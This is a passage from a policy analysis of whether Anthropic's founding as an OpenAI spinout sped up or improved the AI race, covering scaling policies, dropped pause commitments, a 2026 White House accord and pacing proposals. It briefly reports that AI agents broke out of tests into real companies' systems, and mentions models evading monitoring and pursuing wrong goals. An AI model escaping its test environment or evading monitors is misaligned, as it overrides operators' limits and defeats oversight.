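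Franco and Filson (2006) studied the same industry from 1977 to 1997 in *Spin-outs: Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*. Companies with more advanced technology produced more spinouts, and those spinouts lived longer, much as in Detroit. In the paper's model, employees accept lower pay while they learn because they expect to use the knowledge in their own companies. The lower pay compensates the parent in advance, and the result is efficient. That conclusion assumes that there are many companies, each too small to affect the market alone, and that danger to outsiders can be left out. Both assumptions fail for frontier AI, where one more company may change every company's plans and the main worry is harm to outsiders.

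The computer-chip industry is the clearest example of how spinouts affect their parent companies. Eight researchers left William Shockley's laboratory in 1957 because they couldn't bear working for him, and started Fairchild Semiconductor. Shockley's company never recovered. Fairchild then lost one group after another, including Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who founded Intel in 1968 with $2.5 million. Fairchild's engineers had developed a better way to make transistors, using silicon instead of metal for one part, but Intel turned the method into a large business, first in memory chips and then in microprocessors. Fairchild declined as the spinouts took its people and ideas, but they created markets many times larger than anything it had lost.

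Other companies were developing similar inventions at about the same time as Fairchild and Intel. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments built an integrated circuit in 1958, a few months before Noyce worked out a more practical version at Fairchild. Texas Instruments also had a single-chip processor in 1971, the year Intel began selling one. Without Intel, microprocessors would probably have arrived within a year or so of when they did. It is much less certain that another company would have dominated the industry as Intel did. Large language models look similar, since DeepMind matched GPT-3 within months, but no company other than OpenAI and Anthropic had a chatbot close to GPT-4 by the middle of 2023.

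### Whether others replace founders who can't leave

Laws on *non-compete agreements*, which forbid employees to join or start a rival, offer a more direct test of replacement. If someone else always starts a company when one founder can't, places that enforce these agreements should get about as many new companies as places that don't.

*Noncompete Covenants* (Samila and Sorenson, 2011) found that extra venture capital in American metropolitan areas led to more new companies, patents and jobs in states that restricted non-competes than in states that enforced them. More money alone therefore did not produce replacements for founders who could not leave their employers. *Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) found that stricter enforcement reduced the number of spinouts, but those that formed started larger and were more likely to survive. Obstacles seem to stop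 weaker founders first, so they were less likely to stop a group as strong as Amodei's.

This evidence counts only moderately against full replacement. Both studies compare places, and a company that isn't founded in one state may be founded in another. They also cover ordinary startups, which need far less money than a frontier lab.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Ford started his third company in 1903 with $28,000 in cash, roughly $1 million in today's money. Intel started with $2.5 million, or a little over $20 million today. Anthropic's first round was several times larger than Intel's and more than a hundred times larger than Ford's, yet it covered only a small part of costs that have since reached tens of billions of dollars. When almost any skilled mechanic with a few backers can enter an industry, someone else will usually start a company if one founder doesn't. Because a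 frontier lab costs so much more, a replacement needs a team that investors already trust and a supplier willing to provide chips.

An AI startup can rent a data center, which lowers the barrier to entry, much as Ford bought engines from the Dodge brothers instead of building a factory to make them. But a carmaker could start with a few hundred cars and use the profits to grow, whereas a lab has to pay for a whole training run before it knows whether anyone will want the model.

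Klepper's averages also depend on a large number of firms. Chance events affecting individual founders even out among 270 carmakers, but with only three or four contenders, one quarrel can change the count by a third.

Finally, the most productive spinouts in these industries usually pursued something the parent had neglected, as Conner did. Anthropic's founders left to train ever larger language models, which OpenAI was already doing. They disagreed with OpenAI about how to do it and who should be in charge. At least in its first years, then, Anthropic looks more like a case of relocation than Conner does. A replacement for Anthropic is also easier to imagine, because training ever larger models already had other backers.

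### How much of the gap a replacement would have filled

Even a late replacement for Anthropic would have covered part of the period. Claude ranked second in May 2023, 43 months before December 2026. A company that reached the same position ten months later, as Inflection nearly did, would have covered 33 of those months, or 77%. One that reached it 26 months later, like xAI, would have covered 17 months, or 40%.

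It is far from certain that Anthropic's absence would have turned another company into a contender. Several candidates existed, but most spinouts fail, so the chance was perhaps between a third and a half. Multiplying the two ranges gives an average probability of replacement over the whole period, *r*, of between 0.13 and 0.38.

That is much lower than the 0.8 in the earlier illustration, where the harm of adding a contender (*H*) could be almost four times the good done by a careful one (*B*) before the split became a net loss. If a replacement had the same one-in-four chance of being just as careful, *B* has to be at least 90% of *H* when *r* is 0.13, and at least 69% when *r* is 0.38. The possibility of a replacement then helps Anthropic's defenders only a little, and they have to show that its conduct did nearly as much good as its competition did harm.

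The discount is larger for someone who thinks that the number of labs matters mainly once AI can automate its own development. By then a slow replacement would have had time to catch up, so the delay no longer matters and *r* is between a third and a half. *B* would then have to be at least 57% to 73% of *H*. To raise *r* to 0.8, a defender would have to name a second team that could have matched GPT-4 and had the money and the wish to stay independent. Inflection had the money, but its founders chose to join Microsoft.

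## Whether safety-motivated founders changed how the race is run

It was far from certain that another lab would have taken Anthropic's place, so its defenders have to show that its conduct did nearly as much good as its competition did harm. They need evidence that other labs became more careful because of Anthropic, especially in ways that cost them money or slowed them down.

### How scaling policies spread

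Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do, and committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards at each higher level. Models at the time were at level 2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would be at level 3, and Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models' capabilities.

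OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published policies of the same kind. The table compares the first versions. (*Effective compute* is the computation that goes into training, adjusted upward for better methods.)

| Company and policy | Date | Dangers tracked | Growth in effective compute that triggers new tests | When work has to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, models acting on their own | 4 times | Training pauses if the next level's safeguards aren't ready |
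| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, autonomy | 2 times | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy, biology, cyberattacks, AI research | 6 times | Work goes on hold, or the lab takes other precautions |

Anthropic (2026) counts it among the successes of its safety policy that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI took three months, but DeepMind took eight, and its framework left open which safeguards each danger level would need.

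Anthropic was not the only influence on the safety policies of OpenAI and DeepMind. In May 2023, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper by DeepMind researchers with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, had proposed that labs test for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to continue training. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, a nonprofit testing group now called METR, for helping develop its own policy. Governments also pressed the labs. Britain asked them to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced six days before the summit that it was writing one. DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025.

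If the summits would have produced the same promise without Anthropic, its example brought OpenAI's policy forward by at most 14 months and DeepMind's by at most nine. The real figures are probably smaller, because OpenAI was already working on its policy in October 2023. But British officials put "responsible capability scaling" first on their list of recommended practices for the Bletchley summit, so Anthropic and ARC Evals probably influenced the governments too.

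GPT-4o was an early test of OpenAI's framework in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests into a single week to keep its launch date, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and that it had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. The model stayed within the framework's limits, but staff would have had very little time to respond to a bad result.

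### Safeguards, research and laws

In May 2025, Anthropic followed its own policy by applying level 3 safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, though it wasn't sure the model had reached level 3. The safeguards included *classifiers*, separate AI models that scan questions and answers for help with weapons. Classifiers require extra computation, and in Anthropic's research an early version had added about 24% to the computation needed to run Claude. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better ones, and notes that some other companies now use similar classifiers.

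It is less clear that they copied Anthropic. OpenAI introduced a monitor for biological threats with its o3 model in April 2025, a month before Opus 4. Anthropic had published its research on classifiers a few months earlier, so OpenAI may have learned from it, but OpenAI's own framework also gave it a reason to build something similar. Anthropic had also made level 3 easier to reach eight days before releasing Opus 4, by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated thieves among Anthropic's own staff.

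Interpretability research spread faster. In October 2023 Anthropic published work on *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, ideally one for each concept. OpenAI published results from using the method on GPT-4 in June 2024, and DeepMind released a large collection of these networks the following month. But another group had published much the same method a few weeks before Anthropic, and Chris Olah had led similar research at OpenAI before the split. Interpretability research is also easy for rivals to adopt because it doesn't delay a launch.

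In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Only Anthropic's word supports this, but the labs do seem to feel pressure to compete for researchers this way. An OpenAI investor told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

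The most durable result may be in law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic endorsed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI had urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons, so the law makes them keep a framework but lets them weaken it.

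### The promise not to push the frontier

Before Anthropic had a scaling policy, it held back the first Claude. Some people understood this restraint as a lasting commitment. The June 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen had a similar impression. The post describes this as clearly Anthropic's attitude around 2022, "although not a hard public commitment".

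The matter became a public dispute on 4 March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. Critics saw a broken promise. Defenders could answer that Anthropic had compared Opus mainly with the year-old original GPT-4, and that OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo was about as good as Opus. That defence depends heavily on what counts as "meaningfully" advancing the frontier, especially as Opus overtook GPT-4 Turbo to lead LMSYS's public ranking later that month.

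Anthropic had been telling investors something different for at least a year. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a fundraising document in which the company planned a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Most likely, the founders meant to stay behind the frontier in 2022, gave up the idea by early 2023, and never clearly told the people who were relying on it.

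Claude 3's release could have done harm by making OpenAI bring its next model forward. To launch three months sooner, for example, OpenAI would have had to take time from training, product work or safety testing, and testing is probably the easiest to cut. No published account connects the schedule of that next model, GPT-4o, with Claude 3. OpenAI did release it ten weeks after Claude 3, following a single week of safety tests, which looks like what the critics feared. But the launch date fits Google's conference much better, and Google's own models had caught up with GPT-4 in February, before Claude 3 came out.

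Amodei now concedes that although a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this against him, arguing that if Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place, the benefit of leading is only the extra influence, while the harm is all of the extra speed. Amodei answers that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

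### How the promise to pause disappeared

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover ordinary rivals. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, provided it admitted the risk and pressed the American government to act.

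The other two labs soon had similar clauses. DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted them too. In April OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. All three labs had such a clause within six months of Anthropic's October revision, whereas the policies had taken eight months to spread. The spread of the clause is at least as good an example of imitation as the spread of the policies, though each lab could have thought of it on its own.

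On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide list only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. For AI that could do the work of whole research teams, the company's own plan includes monitoring and outside review, but it writes that it can't guarantee safety on its own.

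This is a serious argument, and Polborn's model leads to much the same conclusion about a lone cautious player. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to be the only careful lab eventually. A founder who had made that forecast in 2020 would have had less reason to think a new lab could raise the others' safety standards.

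Anthropic's other reasons are easier to defend. It had expected that a model crossing one of its danger thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests were ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time they ended. GovAI adds that the old rules discouraged companies from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so triggered expensive duties. Some of the highest safeguards may also be impossible for a company to achieve alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

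In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Critics of the race to the top would expect this kind of change, in which a visible practice replaces one that could have delayed a launch by months.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He granted that people could easily have got a different impression. In the discussion of the piece, one critic objected that Anthropic's staff had earlier pointed to the scaling policy as the company's explicit commitment, in contrast to the vague assurances about the frontier. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside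 observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promise worthless. Karnofsky is right about the policy's wording, but the critics are right that a promise with such an exception could not reassure a rival who had read it.

OpenAI also changed course under commercial pressure. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, recalls that it removed its explicit bans on military uses in 2024, and that Jan Leike wrote as he left that year that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In early 2026 Anthropic held out for limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, over concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Secretary of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's conduct was unusual, and it suffered for it. In a race to the top, its main rival would have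 matched its terms. OpenAI instead reached an agreement with the Pentagon and took the contract, and Amodei dismissed OpenAI's account of its safeguards as "safety theater".

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had planned for this kind of rivalry. In its April 2018 charter, the company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

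Anthropic's founding in 2021 came nowhere near triggering the clause, because Anthropic had no model and OpenAI was ahead of everyone. Amodei had fought to protect the clause while he was at OpenAI, but it required nothing of OpenAI until the careful lab he left to start was about to win the race.

By late 2026 the first condition is easier to argue about, since Anthropic's best public model ranks above OpenAI's. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close to AGI, has good values and is careful enough, so its leaders would have to judge people who call them dishonest favorably. The clause also only makes sense if one project is clearly about to finish first. The two companies are nearly level, and if each expects to win, neither has to help the other.

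The promise might have worked better between labs that trusted each other, or with an outside judge. Since 2018 OpenAI has also taken on investors and large commitments to buy computing power, which would make the promise very expensive to keep.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, with Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a committee of each company's board to review the findings. The signatories left open the possibility of making these steps law. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report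 that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other".

Anthropic can claim some of the credit for the accord. Two and a half weeks earlier, Amodei had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Amodei thinks the accord advocates similar steps, although an auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works in its offices.

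But the White House would probably have wanted some agreement even without Anthropic, because AI agents had broken out of tests and into real companies' systems, voters were worried, and both Republican and Democratic communities were fighting new data centers. OpenAI was also slowing work on later models before Amodei published his essay.

The accord also leaves out what Amodei had asked for most urgently. As Gan points out, it has no speed limit and no penalties, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by hurrying. It could still make the race safer if audits somehow led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe in the model would then fall from 75% to about 54%, and adding a common limit on research would lower it to about 4%.

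Trent sees the campaign for pacing as a "moat", a way for the leading companies to protect their position while sounding responsible. The objection would be stronger if Amodei wanted rules that mostly burdened newcomers. In its scaling policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and a limit that applied only at the frontier would let followers catch up. But a limit on everyone could preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as the limit was in force.

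### Proposals to slow down

The labs have since begun to propose limits on how fast they develop AI. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining.

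Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each predict a passage with a total error of 1,000 units. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their errors per token are 0.77 and 0.59. The second model would seem much closer to the limit although it is no better at predicting the passage. Pachocki himself had listed the difficulty of comparing labs as a problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concluded that Pachocki's idea would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down.

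Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses the gains from later training. A lab could also make its number look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. He also wants labs to track how capable the finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

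Kaplan's measures are meant to support a plan that Amodei published four days earlier. Amodei's outline for legislation would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own. It has also delayed training its next model, Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

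Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of these steps. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues meanwhile. A 14-day wait after every new model would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these figures are very uncertain.

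Rumors about Anthropic seem to have brought ChatGPT's release forward by eleven weeks, and a delay of two to four weeks is roughly a fifth to a third of that. But weeks gained just before AI can do its own research may be worth far more than weeks lost in 2022, because safety researchers would have much more relevant models to study. If only Anthropic waits, however, a rival may reach the same point first.

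Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. Lifland calls the wait helpful and good practice for longer ones, but thinks that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and a deal with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits.

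Anthropic's own pace makes its proposals harder to trust. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that figures like these would change if the labs coordinated. That is consistent with what it has argued since February, but it also means that Anthropic will continue to show little restraint until its rivals agree to restrain themselves.

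The exchange between Kaplan and Pachocki is nonetheless some of the better evidence for a race to the top. Their companies, whose leaders despise each other, published data they normally keep secret and argued about how to limit themselves, but neither company has yet accepted a limit that would stop it from training a model it wants to train.

### Protest, resignation and leaving for good

Some of the strongest pressure for caution in autumn 2026 came from employees. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and put the chance of catastrophe within ten years above 10%, according to Trent. More than 1,000 people backed a petition to pace frontier AI development. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson,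 who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

The protests seem to have changed some decisions. Curi reports that Brockman canceled a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticized, and that OpenAI made a last-minute decision to back a California bill for independent audits. Employees said they had helped push the company toward regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the pace of the company's technological progress ultimately drives its policy. OpenAI also fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

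These researchers got results without starting a company. They had leverage because they are scarce and rivals will pay enormous sums for them. Anthropic adds to that leverage because an unhappy OpenAI researcher can credibly threaten to move there, but Meta and Google add to it too.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to quit the frontier labs. Anyone who does so without joining a competitor takes some skill out of the race and adds no new contender, which avoids the main objection to Anthropic's founding.

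The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organization gets worse, the members who care most about quality often leave first, which removes the people most likely to demand improvement. Coxon's warning carried more weight because colleagues inside Anthropic confirmed it. If they had all left with him, the company could have replaced them with people who worried less. And if careful researchers are most common at Anthropic, a general walkout would hurt it more than its less careful rivals.

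People who leave AI labs can still influence them from outside. After leaving OpenAI, Paul Christiano set up a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Its testing team, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023, and later helped Anthropic write the scaling policy that rival labs followed. ARC Evals trained no competing model, so its work did not speed up the race. But it needed labs to give it access, and Anthropic was the first to turn its ideas into a company policy. Scaling policies, the best-documented improvement in how the race is run, therefore came from both people who left to start a rival lab and people who left to start a nonprofit.

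Leaving a lab without founding a rival is also hard to sustain. When Leike quit OpenAI in 2024, he joined Anthropic the same month, because research on advanced models requires access to them. Bengio instead started a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop AI that explains the world without acting in it. It began with about $30 million, far too little to train a frontier model. OpenAI was also a nonprofit until it needed more computing power than its donors would pay for.
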